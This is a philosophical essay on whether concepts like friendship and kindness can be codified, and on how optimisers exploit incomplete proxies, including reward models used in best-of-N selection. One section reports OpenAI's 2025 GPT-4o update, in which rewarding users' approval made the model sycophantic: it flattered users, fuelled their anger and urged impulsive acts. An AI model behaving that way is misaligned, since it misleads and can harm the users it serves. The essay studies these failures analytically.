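Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with dissimilar molecular structures. Whatever they have in common, they also share with many stones that aren't jade, so the concept is shapeless. Yet a buyer who wants jade can order "jadeite or nephrite". If she can test the stones' composition, no supplier can fill the order with anything else, however hard he looks for something cheaper. Shapelessness alone therefore doesn't guarantee counterfeits, because only uncodifiability rules out an exact specification.

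Tsu dismisses disjunctions like this one as trivial. He argues that nobody would defend general moral principles by noting that all acts of stealing and killing are acts of stealing or killing, because such a list does not codify morality "in any robust sense". He is right that the list doesn't explain what makes the acts wrong, but the buyer wants the right stones, not an explanation of why one word covers both kinds. Tsu also holds that uncodifiability entails shapelessness, because if right acts shared a natural property, a principle could connect that property with rightness. This argument assumes that a finite rule could state the property.

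Learning about one clause in a list gives no evidence about the others. Kim, in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, considers the generalisation that jade is green. Suppose that millions of samples have all been green, but records then show that they were all jadeite. The samples would be no evidence about nephrite, the other kind of jade. We can also divide emeralds into African and non-African, but African emeralds are evidence about the others because all emeralds are alike in the relevant ways. If friendship consists of forty unrelated kinds, a designer who has studied thirty-nine of them may have learned nothing about the fortieth.

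But that gap need not produce counterfeits. A buyer who orders only jadeite will miss all the nephrite, but every stone she gets will be jade. Leaving out an alternative makes a specification reject genuine cases, while leaving out a requirement can make it accept false ones. The company defined friendship by a list of requirements and left one out, which let the coached pairs through.

### How many concepts have a short description

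Most possible concepts are far less convenient than jade. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe a pair of people, such as whether they write every week and whether they have met. These features have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, called states. A concept divides the states into those it covers and those it doesn't, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible concepts, a number with 309 digits.

Any description can be written as a string of bits, and fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings are shorter than 1,000 bits. In a given language, each string describes at most one concept, so fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ concepts have a description that short. That is fewer than one in 16 million. Almost every concept needs a description about as long as a table listing whether it applies to each state. But that table takes only 1,024 bits, and every concept has one, so all of these concepts can be codified.

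This argument doesn't show that kindness is one of the concepts that can't be described more briefly than by listing every case. Someone who knew which of 1,000 of the states a randomly chosen concept applied to could only guess about the other 24. People who have learned the word "kind" from examples seem to judge new cases much better than chance, so kindness is probably not like a randomly chosen concept, though its shortest description may still be very long.

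A table that lists a verdict for every combination of features becomes unmanageable as the number of features grows. Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. Thirty ingredients allow 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 different salads, and someone who imagined one every second would need about 34 years to compare them all. Rating each ingredient separately would not work, because sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may both be delicious but disgusting together. Holists argue that reasons also interact in this way. A table for thirty features would fit in about 134 megabytes, but somebody would have to supply more than a billion verdicts. A table for 300 features would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms.

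Stenseke distinguishes problems that no algorithm can solve from problems that algorithms can solve only with unrealistic amounts of time or memory. We need a similar distinction for descriptions. Nobody could write the table for 300 features, but it is finite, so any concept defined over those features is codifiable in principle. A concept can lack a finite rule only if the range of cases is unbounded. To construct such a concept, we can number all the finite descriptions and all the cases, and let the concept cover case *n* exactly when description *n* does not, so that every description gets at least one case wrong.

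The number of possible kind acts may be unlimited, so kindness could be uncodifiable in this strict sense. But a system might only answer letters of at most 2,000 characters with replies of at most 2,000 characters. If only the words of the letter and the reply matter, there are finitely many cases, so some finite rule separates the kind replies from the rest. The designer's difficulty would be the length of that rule.

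### Events that every finite description misses

An uncodifiable concept might still have finite descriptions that are almost always right. A stronger claim is that every finite description leaves a substantial error. *Undescribable Events* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2006) models this possibility for contracts. In the model, people know the probabilities and consequences of certain events, but every finite description of those events is inaccurate enough to affect how well off people expect to be.

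In the working-paper version, Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2003) start with Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court, who doubted that he could define hard-core pornography but wrote, "I know it when I see it". Their other example is academic tenure. A department could promise tenure to anyone with a certain number of papers in a top journal, but that rule would be too crude, and they know of no US research department that has adopted a complete one in advance. Committees decide case by case, even though a rule would save work and reduce complaints of bias.

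In the model, two people want to insure each other. One will receive some income if an event Z occurs, and the other will receive it if Z does not occur. Both dislike risk, so they want a contract that makes whoever gets the income share it. The difficulty is describing Z to a court, because each state of the world is an infinite list of yes-or-no features and a contract can mention only finitely many of them. The court can verify everything that happens, unlike in the problem of non-contractibility, where it could not check the relevant facts even if both people knew them.

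Al-Najjar and colleagues prove that there can be an event Z, with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, such that

P(Z | A) = P(Z)

for every set of states A that has a finite description and a positive probability. One way to construct Z is to toss a coin for each state to decide whether it belongs. Every set with a finite description and a positive probability contains infinitely many states, and about half of them will end up in Z. No finite description then helps anyone predict Z. A payment that depended on such a description would only add risk, so the best finite contract is no contract at all.

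Friendship is not like Z, because two people who write to each other every day are more likely to be friends than two strangers are. Roberts explicitly allows that a shapeless concept can have a rough descriptive account. Al-Najjar and colleagues also sketch intermediate cases, in which some features help to predict the event but no finite description gets arbitrarily close to it. In these cases, the best contract uses whatever finite descriptions can capture and ignores the rest.

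Such a case differs from a complex pattern in how the error changes as the description grows. Suppose ten clauses about friendship misclassify 20 per cent of pairs. If friendship has a complex pattern, a hundred clauses might reduce the error to 5 per cent and a thousand to 1 per cent, and longer descriptions could bring it as close to zero as we like. If friendship is an intermediate undescribable event, a hundred clauses might reduce the error to 12 per cent and a thousand to 10.5 per cent, but no description could bring it below 10 per cent.

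Al-Najjar and colleagues themselves prove that persistent error of this kind requires unusual assumptions. The main one concerns probability. They define the probability of a set of states as its long-run frequency in a numbered sequence, so the even-numbered states have a probability of one half and each single state has a probability of zero. Standard probability theory is *countably additive*, meaning that the probabilities of separate events add up even if there are infinitely many of them. Under that rule, the whole sequence would have a probability of zero because each state does, but in the model it has a probability of one.

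With standard probabilities, persistent error is impossible for any event that the features determine in the usual mathematical sense. For any margin of error, some finite description is wrong about the event less often than that. This is easy to show when the states can be numbered. Their probabilities add up to one, so a finite number of states account for, say, 99.9 per cent of the total probability. A finite number of features is enough to tell those states apart, and a designer can list which of them belong to the event. The description can then be wrong only about the remaining 0.1 per cent.

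Al-Najjar and colleagues' result also requires the states that can occur to be a very small part of all possible lists of features. If we generated a list by tossing a coin for each feature, the chance of getting a state that can occur would have to be zero. They accept that rejecting these assumptions means, in a sense, giving up the formal idea of an event too complex to describe in a language that can distinguish every state.

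The choice of language matters too. In one of their constructions, Z consists of the odd-numbered states. The numbers aren't among the features, so the court would need an infinite list of which state has which number to apply that description. Cullity's suggestion that new descriptive concepts might capture an evaluative one faces a similar difficulty, because a new word helps a designer only if someone can convey what it covers.

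Error can therefore keep shrinking as a description gets longer, even if the concept has no pattern, because the description is just a list and its items need not have anything in common. If standard probabilities apply and the features settle which acts are kind, finite descriptions of kindness can get as close as we like, even if kindness is both shapeless and uncodifiable. This makes it harder to explain counterfeits by claiming that descriptions always miss a large share of cases. But a designer can still get counterfeits, because the error is only guaranteed to be small on average.

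### Why a small average error can mislead

Suppose 110,000 pairs of people use the friendship app, and 10,000 of the pairs are friends. The proxy accepts all the friends and 1 per cent of the others, which makes 10,000 genuine cases and 1,000 counterfeits. It classifies more than 99 per cent of all pairs correctly. If the system picks one of the accepted pairs at random, it gets a counterfeit about 9 per cent of the time. Now suppose every counterfeit is easier to produce than any real friendship, because credits are easier to supply than years of shared experience. If the system picks the accepted pair that is easiest to produce, it gets a counterfeit every time.

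*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a general formula for the random pick. Let *p* be the share of genuine cases in the whole population, α the share of false cases that the proxy accepts, and β the share of genuine cases that it rejects. The share of accepted cases that are genuine is

p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α].

Here *p* is 1/11, α is 0.01 and β is 0, so the answer is 10/11. If α is 0, as it is for the buyer who orders only jadeite, the answer is 1 whatever β is, as long as the proxy accepts some genuine cases.

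The formula doesn't apply when the system picks the option that takes the fewest resources, because that choice depends on where the errors are. If counterfeits took more resources than real friendships, the same proxy would never lead the system to a counterfeit. Counterfeits are likely to take fewer when the proxy omits something that requires a lot of resources, because they can leave it out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem relies on the same reasoning.

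The chance of ending up with a counterfeit also depends on how much the system searches. The next table shows this chance as the designers lengthen the specification to exclude more counterfeits while still accepting all 10,000 friends. In the third column, the system draws fifty accepted pairs at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the cheapest.

| Counterfeits accepted | Random pick | Cheapest of 50 | Cheapest of all |
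|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 39.2% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A longer specification greatly helps the system that looks at fifty pairs, but it helps the system that looks at all of them only once no counterfeits remain. So an uncodifiable concept can leave a powerful optimiser with something to exploit even if the average error is tiny, and so can a codifiable one if the designers leave out one necessary clause.

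AI developers face a version of this problem when they have a language model produce N answers and keep the one that scores highest on a *reward model*, a program trained to rate answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for this procedure, which is the case in the bottom row of the table. The guarantees are much weaker for a reward model that is only nearly right. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that knowing how often a reward model puts two answers in the wrong order, even combined with a measure of divergence, isn't enough to set a limit on the loss that holds for every problem.

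A low average error does offer some protection when it measures the size of the mistakes and the search is limited. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) bounds the loss using the mean squared error, the number of answers and how well the language model's answers cover the good ones. In the worst case, however, the smallest achievable loss falls only with the cube root of the mean squared error, so making that error a thousand times smaller makes the loss about ten times smaller.

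The usual accuracy tests for reward models resemble the random pick more than the cheapest pick. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) treats a test set as pairs of answers drawn independently of each other, and derives a relation between accuracy on such pairs and the loss from optimisation. But the derivation assumes that the true scores and the errors are both normally distributed, and that only the regressional form of Goodhart's law applies.

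When extreme errors are common enough, even a very high correlation between the measure and the goal may not make selection safe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that safely selecting the top 1 per cent of cases can require a correlation of 0.99995. They also construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same finite variance at every level of the goal, yet the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

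### What evidence could tell the explanations apart

One possible test is to keep lengthening a description of friendship and measure its error on new cases. If the error levelled off well above zero, it would seem less likely that friendship follows a complex pattern. The experimenters would first have to rule out faulty measurement, since message logs don't record people's motives. If the error kept falling, that would show the descriptions were getting better at picking out which relationships are friendships. It wouldn't show that friendships had anything in common, because a growing list of unrelated kinds could also reduce the error.

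Kim's discussion of jade suggests a better test for a shape. Experimenters could fit a description to friendships between colleagues and neighbours, then apply it to chess partners who never talk about themselves. If it correctly separated friends from non-friends among the chess partners without a new clause, that would be evidence of a real similarity, like that among emeralds. If every new kind of friendship needed its own clause, friendship would look more like jade, but that result would be less conclusive because the description might have captured a superficial feature of the first two groups and missed a deeper one that all three shared.

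The experimenters could also search for counterfeits. A system would look for the easiest way to satisfy the description, people would judge whether the result was genuine, and the experimenters would add a clause whenever it wasn't. If the designers had forgotten only a few conditions, the counterfeits should soon stop. If they kept appearing for thousands of rounds, the concept might follow a very complex pattern or be uncodifiable, and the counterfeits could become rarer in either case.

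No finite record of such tests can prove that a concept is uncodifiable, because a list of the recorded verdicts is itself a finite rule that fits them. But a rule that fits every recorded verdict may not fit the next one. "Grue" and "green", for example, agree about everything examined so far and differ afterwards. In the example with ten features, 1,000 verdicts still leave 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible concepts. Similarly, error may level off after falling steadily for a thousand clauses, then start to fall again once someone finds the right clause.

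A finite record can still make one explanation much more likely than another. If 1,000 verdicts were as random as coin tosses, the chance that some rule shorter than 100 bits would fit them all would be less than one in 2⁹⁰⁰. A short rule that did fit would therefore be strong evidence that the verdicts followed a rule, though not that the cases had a shape. Failing to find a short rule is weaker evidence that no rule exists, because the rule may be long.

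Even when a rule has worked, the evidence for it covers only cases like those already recorded. An optimiser may produce cases that nobody has encountered, and designers may learn as little about them from the record as a buyer would learn about nephrite from millions of samples of jadeite.

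## Counterfeit friendship and kindness, tested case by case

People can also search for counterfeits by hand, starting with the loosest definition of friendship the app's designers might have tried. The useful part is learning why each definition fails.

### Contact, disclosure and help

Suppose the company counts two people as friends if they write to each other every day. A landlord and tenant who argue daily about a broken boiler would count as friends, and so would two users whose phones send "good morning" automatically. We can see without a theory of value that the definition leaves out nearly everything about friendship.

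The designers add a requirement that the two tell each other private things. The app supplies probing questions, and strangers answer them freely. Some answer honestly, which shows that the definition is still incomplete, since people can confide in someone they never want to meet again. Other users make their secrets up. This is a measurement failure, because the definition already requires real secrets but the app can only check for messages that read like them.

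If the next condition is mutual help, two business partners who confide in each other and keep careful count of their favours now pass as friends. Michael Stocker's *La schizophrénie des théories éthiques contemporaines* (2008), the French version of a 1976 article, describes a more convincing counterfeit, in which hedonistic egoists ultimately care only about their own pleasure. They can still have absorbing conversations, eat delicious meals together and go to interesting films. But Stocker argues that they cannot have love or friendship, because each would accept any substitute for the other that had the same effects on him. The counterfeit passes because the specification again omits a condition, this time one about motives.

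The clauses about contact and disclosure also exclude real friends, such as old colleagues who meet once a year and chess partners who never talk about themselves. Neth notes that some proxies measure only something that tends to accompany what people want, not any part of it. Contact and disclosure seem to be proxies of this kind, so adding more clauses like them might never produce a definition of friendship.

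### Caring about a friend for her own sake

The designers therefore require each person to care about the other for her own sake. Stocker considers this essential to friendship. The friend, or her welfare, must be a final aim, wanted for no further purpose. The clause also identifies something that the old colleagues, the quarrelling neighbours and the silent chess partners may have in common, however differently they behave.

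Excluding selfish people would not be enough. Stocker asks the reader to imagine recovering from a long illness in hospital, bored, when Smith arrives for yet another visit. You thank him for crossing town to cheer you up, and he protests that he always tries to do his duty. At first you take this for modesty, but as you talk you realize he means it literally. He came because he thought he ought to, or because he knows nobody who needs cheering up more and is easier to cheer up. Smith is not selfish, and his visits do you good, but something is missing from them.

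Some motives come closer than Smith's but still fall short. Someone who spends time with you to increase the total pleasure in the world would do the same with anyone who yielded as much. Someone who thinks love is good in itself and wants as much of it as possible could exchange you for anyone who provided as much. In Stocker's view, even someone who seeks the love between the two of you is after that love and not you.

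The company could write a clause to exclude each of these people, since we can describe all their motives without evaluating them, but it could not check the clauses from message logs. Even if it had an instrument that read motives perfectly, two users who met on holiday in excellent spirits might still meet the definition. Each sincerely wants the other to be happy, for no further purpose, but would lose interest if the other fell ill or lost her job. The definition omits what would happen in circumstances that have not arisen.

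### Concern that would persist if circumstances changed

Philip Pettit's book *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) is about conditions of this kind. Pettit's *Restating the claims* (2018), a reply to critics, summarises the theory. Friendship, honesty and respect each involve a *thin benefit*, which for friendship is favour, for honesty truth-telling and for respect restraint. To give somebody the full good, a person must provide the thin benefit and be disposed to provide it *robustly*. Applied to friendship, the account has two conditions:

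- You actually favour your friend.
- You would also favour her under any variation of the circumstances in which the reasons of friendship remain in place and nothing disrupts their effect.

A weightier consideration can disrupt their effect, and so can anything that "by accepted criteria" would excuse you or exempt you from blame. Otherwise even very improbable variations count. Pettit mentions a lover who would stop caring if his partner changed jobs or gained weight. He may be very unlikely ever to stop, but his partner wants more than a high probability that he will keep caring.

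On Pettit's account, friendship differs from a high expected amount of help. In one example, Ann has a 1 per cent chance of losing her job. Ben would help her with any difficulty as long as she kept it. Carla would help her whether she kept it or not, but is too ill to help anyone 5 per cent of the time. Ben can be expected to help 99 per cent of the time and Carla 95 per cent, so a system that maximised expected help would choose Ben. Pettit would count only Carla as Ann's friend, because her illness excuses her from helping, while Ann's unemployment does not excuse Ben.

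Pettit's explanation is that people want different kinds of protection from nature and from each other. They get vaccinated to make infection less likely. But they want the law to protect them even from people who bear them no ill will, because they don't want to depend on those people continuing to feel that way. A friend's disposition gives similar security, since she does not calculate each time whether she would gain by letting you down.

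While Ann has a job, Ben's record is better than Carla's. *The Robust Demands of the Good*, Hurley's review of Pettit's book of the same title, explains a distinction Pettit draws that fits this problem. An honest person and an opportunist who both tell you the truth perform the same *act* but different *actions*, because what a person is disposed to do is part of the action. The app logs only acts. The company could falsely tell Ben that Ann had lost her job and see what he did, but it could not stage every change that might put him off.

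Even with perfect knowledge of everyone's dispositions, the designers would have to say which excuses count. Suppose they ask users and list the usual answers: illness, work, family duties and prior engagements. The system then finds Dan, who cares about Ann and would help her unless he had an excuse on the list. He would miss her mother's funeral for a routine dental appointment, because that is a prior engagement. Friends excuse each other for prior engagements, but not for that one. The designers now need to specify how important an engagement must be compared with what the friend needs.

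### The conditioned stranger

Hurley doubts that robust favour is enough for friendship, however carefully anyone specifies the excuses. He imagines a stranger permanently conditioned, by a procedure like the one in *A Clockwork Orange*, to favour him in every relevant circumstance. The stranger might be more reliable than Hurley's friends. Hurley would value the favours but would not think he had gained another friend.

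The example shows that robust favour is not enough for friendship. This is less damaging to Pettit than it sounds, because he wanted to identify a structure that friendship shares with honesty and respect, not to analyse friendship fully. He readily accepts another critic's remark that love "encompasses many more things" than a robust disposition to provide care.

The app's definition already requires each person to care about the other for the other's own sake. Suppose the procedure conditions two strangers to care about each other in this way for the rest of their lives. I expect people to disagree about whether the two are friends. One reason to say they are is that ordinary affection also has causes nobody chose, such as temperament and upbringing. Anyone who thinks they are counterfeits must add a clause to the definition about how their concern began, perhaps that it grew out of their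 dealings with each other.

That clause has difficult cases too. A friendship presumably still counts if a matchmaker introduced the friends, or if therapy made a withdrawn man able to grow fond of people, although the therapy may have changed him as much as the conditioning changed the strangers. The designers could try to list the acceptable causes, or they could write that the concern must arise "in the right way" and leave someone else to decide what that means.

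### Kindness

The same procedure works for kindness. Suppose a woman writes that she is waiting for the result of a cancer test, and a system has to send her a kind reply. Each row of the table adds a requirement to those above it.

| The reply must | A reply that passes without being kind | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| use warm words | a cheerful greeting that ignores her news | omission |
| offer comfort about the test | a promise that the result will be fine | omission |
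| contain nothing false | accurate survival figures that she dreads seeing | omission |
| contain only what she wants to hear | true remarks chosen to support her wish to skip the appointment | omission |
| do her good | a reply that fits the designers' account of what does people good, but not her | omission, or no adequate description |

The first four failures are easy to describe once noticed. The last requirement is different because "good" is an evaluative word. As with refusing a child chocolate, frankness could be kind to one patient and cruel to another, and the designers would have to specify what makes the difference.

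None of the requirements covers the writer's motive, and for some purposes none needs to. Stocker points out that people can feed the sick well whatever their reasons, and the same may be true of writing a comforting letter. But when we call a person kind, we usually mean more than that she once sent one. According to Hurley, Pettit counts kindness among the goods that require a robust disposition, so a kind person must be ready to help when she is tired or when nobody will thank her. A company that wants kind letters could therefore require much less than a company that wants a kind correspondent, because a kind correspondent raises all the problems about motive and excuses that friendship does.

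### What remains in "for her own sake" and "appropriate"

Wanting something for a friend "for her own sake" means wanting it as a final aim. That is a psychological state, so someone can apply the phrase without an evaluative outlook, even though it sounds as if they would need one. An anthropologist can report that a mother wants her son to be happy for his own sake without thinking that this is a good thing to want. She could test this by finding out whether the mother would still want it if his happiness brought her no pleasure, money or reputation.

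Friends want what is good for each other, but they are often wrong about what that is. They need only want what they *believe* is good, and we can report a belief about value without sharing it. So we can usually describe a friend's concern for someone's welfare without evaluating what is good for that person. There must be some limit to how mistaken a friend can be. If Dan sincerely believed that suffering purified people and arranged for Ann to suffer, it would be hard to call him her friend. Deciding where the limit lies may require an evaluation, but ordinary cases do not come close to it.

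Stocker worries about a different obscurity, namely what someone values in a friend. We are inclined to list qualities such as wit and loyalty, but then anyone else with the same qualities should do as well. If we leave out the qualities, only a bare individual remains, with nothing about her to value. Stocker doesn't claim to have resolved this. But the difficulty also arises for concepts that aren't evaluative. A child attached to one blanket may refuse an exact copy, and it is just as hard to say what she is attached to, even though we can describe her attachment without evaluating it.

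So a psychological description could capture most of what "for her own sake" means, even if instances of this kind of concern, like the pains Väyrynen discusses, share no pattern that can be described in non-psychological terms.

"Appropriate" is harder to remove. Sometimes it is only a placeholder, as when Pettit writes that a friend acts out of the "appropriate disposition". He has already described that disposition, so we could use his description instead. But when we say that a dental appointment is not an appropriate reason to miss a funeral, we are weighing the appointment against the funeral.

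Appealing to "accepted criteria" does not seem to avoid this problem. A sociologist could record which excuses a community accepts without endorsing any of them, but communities can accept bad ones. Federica Gregoratto, one of the critics Pettit replies to, argues that the usual norms of romantic love can put women in the power of men, and that couples should replace those norms. Another critic, Dorothea Gädeke, treats respect as more basic than love. Pettit welcomes this idea because it would explain why love does not require anyone to be slavish or to put a third person's life at risk. Someone who corrects a community's criteria in the name of respect is evaluating them, so this part of the remainder seems to be evaluative.

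But it is narrower than shapelessness would lead us to expect. On the repaired definition, friends share a descriptive feature, a mutual and lasting concern for each other's own sake, and the dispute is about what may excuse a lapse in it. Comparing a funeral with a dental appointment doesn't take special insight into friendship, since an employer deciding whether to grant a day's leave would make the same comparison. This fits Elstein and Hurka's idea of a thin evaluation embedded in a description.

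Defenders of shapelessness can reasonably answer that an optimiser will look for exactly the cases where the excuses are in dispute. Dan satisfied every clause and was still a poor friend. If nothing descriptive determines how important things are, then nothing descriptive determines exactly where friendship ends. The repairs leave that possibility open, but they don't favour it over the alternative that how important things are follows a pattern nobody has written down.

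### Goods that a score spoils

Suppose the designers solve all these problems. They have a complete psychological description of friendship and an instrument that applies it without error, and they offer 100 credits to every pair who satisfy it. Many users want the credits and set out to earn them. They will fail, for a reason that has nothing to do with the quality of the description:

1. Two people are friends only if each cares about the other as a final aim.
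2. Someone who acts as a friend only in order to earn credits has the credits as her final aim.
3. So nobody who acts only in order to earn the credits is a friend.

A complete description of friendship may use only descriptive terms, but it has to include a condition about motive. Real friends can satisfy the description and even collect the credits, as long as the credits are not why they are friends. People who are only pursuing the score violate the motive condition. If the company had only its message logs, these users would also have a reason to hide their motives, and the more accurately the company explained what it was looking for, the better they could pretend.

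This cause of counterfeits is separate from omission, complexity, faulty measurement and shapelessness. It follows from Stocker's claim that friendship essentially contains certain motives and excludes others. It does not affect every good. A person who keeps a promise out of fear for his reputation has still kept it, and a robot that cleans a kitchen for a reward still leaves the kitchen clean.

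*States That Are Essentially By-Products* (Elster, 1983) describes a broader class of mental and social states that can come about only as by-products of actions people take for other ends, because trying to produce these states prevents them. Elster's example is spontaneity, which nobody achieves by trying. He identifies two mistakes people make about these states. The moral fallacy is to try to bring one about because it is desirable. The intellectual fallacy is to see that one exists and assume that somebody brought it about on purpose. For example, a manager might credit a team-building programme for friendships that formed independently of it.

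Friendship fits Elster's definition only in part. People join choirs to make friends, and some succeed. Stocker considers an egoist who cultivates a real concern for other people because he realises that friendship would give him great pleasure. He would have to forget why he had started, and perhaps set a mental alarm clock to remind him now and then to check whether the friendship was giving him that pleasure. Stocker thinks this might be possible but would make for a divided and unsatisfying life. The choir member has an easier task, because she can stop thinking about her plan once she has come to like someone.

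Elster begins with a person who tries to produce such a state in himself, but trying to produce it in others is different. A university might put first-year students in shared kitchens because friendships improve its satisfaction ratings. The friendships can still be real, since the students aren't thinking about the ratings. The friendship app could likewise arrange for people with common interests to meet, without ever mentioning a score. So pursuing a score spoils a friendship when the would-be friends pursue it, but not necessarily when a third party does. This limits how many counterfeits this cause can explain, although it explains the coached pairs very well.

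### When people adopt the score as their own

The coached pairs know they are not friends. It would be more troubling if users came to believe in the score. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how this happens. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, and its surroundings, often an institution, present a simplified and usually numerical version of them. That version then comes to dominate the agent's reasoning without being modified.

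Nguyen's opening example is about a relative who had looked forward to a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley, who wore step-counting Fitbits. They wouldn't go to the opera with her because it meant too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than friendship. The Fitbits gave them a clear number for steps, and they had no similar device for art or friendship.

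Suppose somebody had invented the Friendbit, a device that measures friendship. If the holiday went wrong only because the measurements omitted friendship, the Friendbit should have fixed it. John and Shelley would probably have come to dinner, but they might have come to raise their score, as Smith came to the hospital out of duty, and their friend might have enjoyed the dinner less if she had known. Adding the missing measurement would fix the omission but create a new problem with their motive.

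Capture is different from responding to an incentive. Nguyen draws on a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of American law school rankings. Administrators had to pursue a higher rank to keep donations and applicants, even if their own values had not changed, but most prospective students seemed to care about the rank itself. The coached pairs are like the administrators, because they would stop if the credits stopped.

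In a subtler form, which Nguyen calls *application capture*, people still describe their values as before but use the metric to judge whether they have achieved them. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge an article's success by its citations. Users of the friendship app might likewise say that friendship means caring about someone, then check their scores to find out who their friends are. If a test relies on people like this to recognise counterfeits, their verdicts will agree with the score, and the gap between proxy and verdict will close without the friendships improving.

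A fuller description may not prevent this. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee that produced the index published a long report with the ranking, warning that the number was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to improve their rank, even though a higher rank brought no concrete reward.

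Using a proxy doesn't always lead to capture, either. Someone can follow a step count for a few months, ask herself whether she feels healthier, and drop it if she doesn't. Nguyen does not call this capture, because the person still judges the step count by a fuller idea of health. The people who met through the app could use its reminders the same way.

### Approval as a reward for machines

AI developers use a score of this kind when they train a language model on users' approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

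One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, according to an OpenAI passage quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI says it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. OpenAI is describing an omission, since a thumbs-up records how a user feels just after reading a reply but not how she feels a month after following its advice.

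*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the episode, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update missed the problem. Testers were told to focus on tone and style, but were not explicitly told to check for sycophancy. Some still thought the model seemed slightly "off". But in A/B tests, which compare how users respond to different versions, users rated the update positively, which persuaded OpenAI to release it.

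The testers may have noticed something that the measurements missed. Their reaction does not show that it was impossible to describe, since OpenAI described the behaviour in some detail a week after the release. The decision to launch seems to fit Nguyen's observation that a group can agree on what it values and still let whichever metric is at hand drive its decisions. The quick withdrawal looks more like controlled use of a proxy, because the company abandoned the result when it proved harmful.

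The episode is weaker evidence about what caused the flattery, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. DeepLearning.AI's article adds that the new signal weakened the influence of other reward models. To isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data, OpenAI would have to compare two versions of the model that differed only in that data.

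Flattery also damages the shared effort to find out the truth, as well as the advice itself. Stocker imagines a patient in a psychiatric hospital who asks when he can leave. His psychiatrist answers, "Very soon." The patient then learns that the psychiatrist tells people whatever he thinks it would do them good to hear. The patient might learn to decode the answers, but the two would no longer be trying to find out the truth together. Similarly, a user who knew that a model praised plans to win approval could no longer treat its praise as evidence that her plan was good, even if it was.

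A model trained on approval does not necessarily want approval in the way the coached pairs want credits. Evolution favoured parents whose care helped their children survive, but parents don't love their children in order to leave descendants. Likewise, a score can select for a disposition without becoming the motive behind it. So the argument about motives applies to a program only if its final aim is the score. Otherwise, the program is better compared to Hurley's stranger, whom a third party conditioned to be agreeable.

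That comparison suits companion programs, which offer conversation in the manner of a friend or partner. Such a program could easily satisfy the early clauses, since it can write every day, discuss any secret and help with most problems that words can solve. It might also be more robust than many people, since it need not lose patience with a user who falls ill or loses her job. But its behaviour could change overnight if the company released an update, as ChatGPT's did twice within a few days. Pettit discusses Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Even if her husband lets her read and wear whatever she likes, she can do so only because he permits it. A user whose companion is unfailingly attentive depends on the company's permission in much the same way.

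## What trained models show about learning evaluative concepts from examples

The friendship company could stop writing definitions of friendship and instead show a neural network thousands of pairs that people have sorted into friends and non-friends. Training adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, until its output matches people's labels. The designers can then test the network on new pairs.

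This suggests another argument that evaluative concepts have a descriptive pattern. A trained network is a finite list of numbers with instructions for combining them, and an engineer could print all of it without using an evaluative word. If the network classifies new cases of kindness and cruelty correctly, it seems to be the kind of rule that could not exist if evaluative concepts were uncodifiable. Jackson, Pettit and Smith inferred a pattern from people's success with new cases but could not state it, whereas the network's rule is already written down, even if nobody can follow it.

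The argument doesn't count against shapelessness, because the rule might amount to a very long list. It also depends on the network's input, which for a language model is sentences that can already contain evaluations. In the experiment described next, for example, one situation is speaking loudly in a library because you are mad at the librarian "for no good reason", so the person who wrote it had already judged the reason.

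### Delphi

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced Delphi, a network with 11 billion weights that returns a short verdict on any everyday situation a user types in. They took a model that already handled English and common-sense questions and trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements. Some of Delphi's verdicts use thick concepts. Driving a friend to the airport in the morning is "considerate", but doing it without bringing your licence is "irresponsible".

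Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' on 92.8 per cent of the situations kept out of its training, compared with 60.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3. A later version of the paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), reports 79.5 per cent for GPT-4 given no examples.

Delphi also handled some of the reversals that holists emphasise. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 such situations by adding details to simple acts. The added details always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, but the size of the shift also matched in only 74.5 per cent of cases. So a finite rule can follow many reversals like those in Kirchin's chocolate example, at least when a short phrase describes the circumstances.

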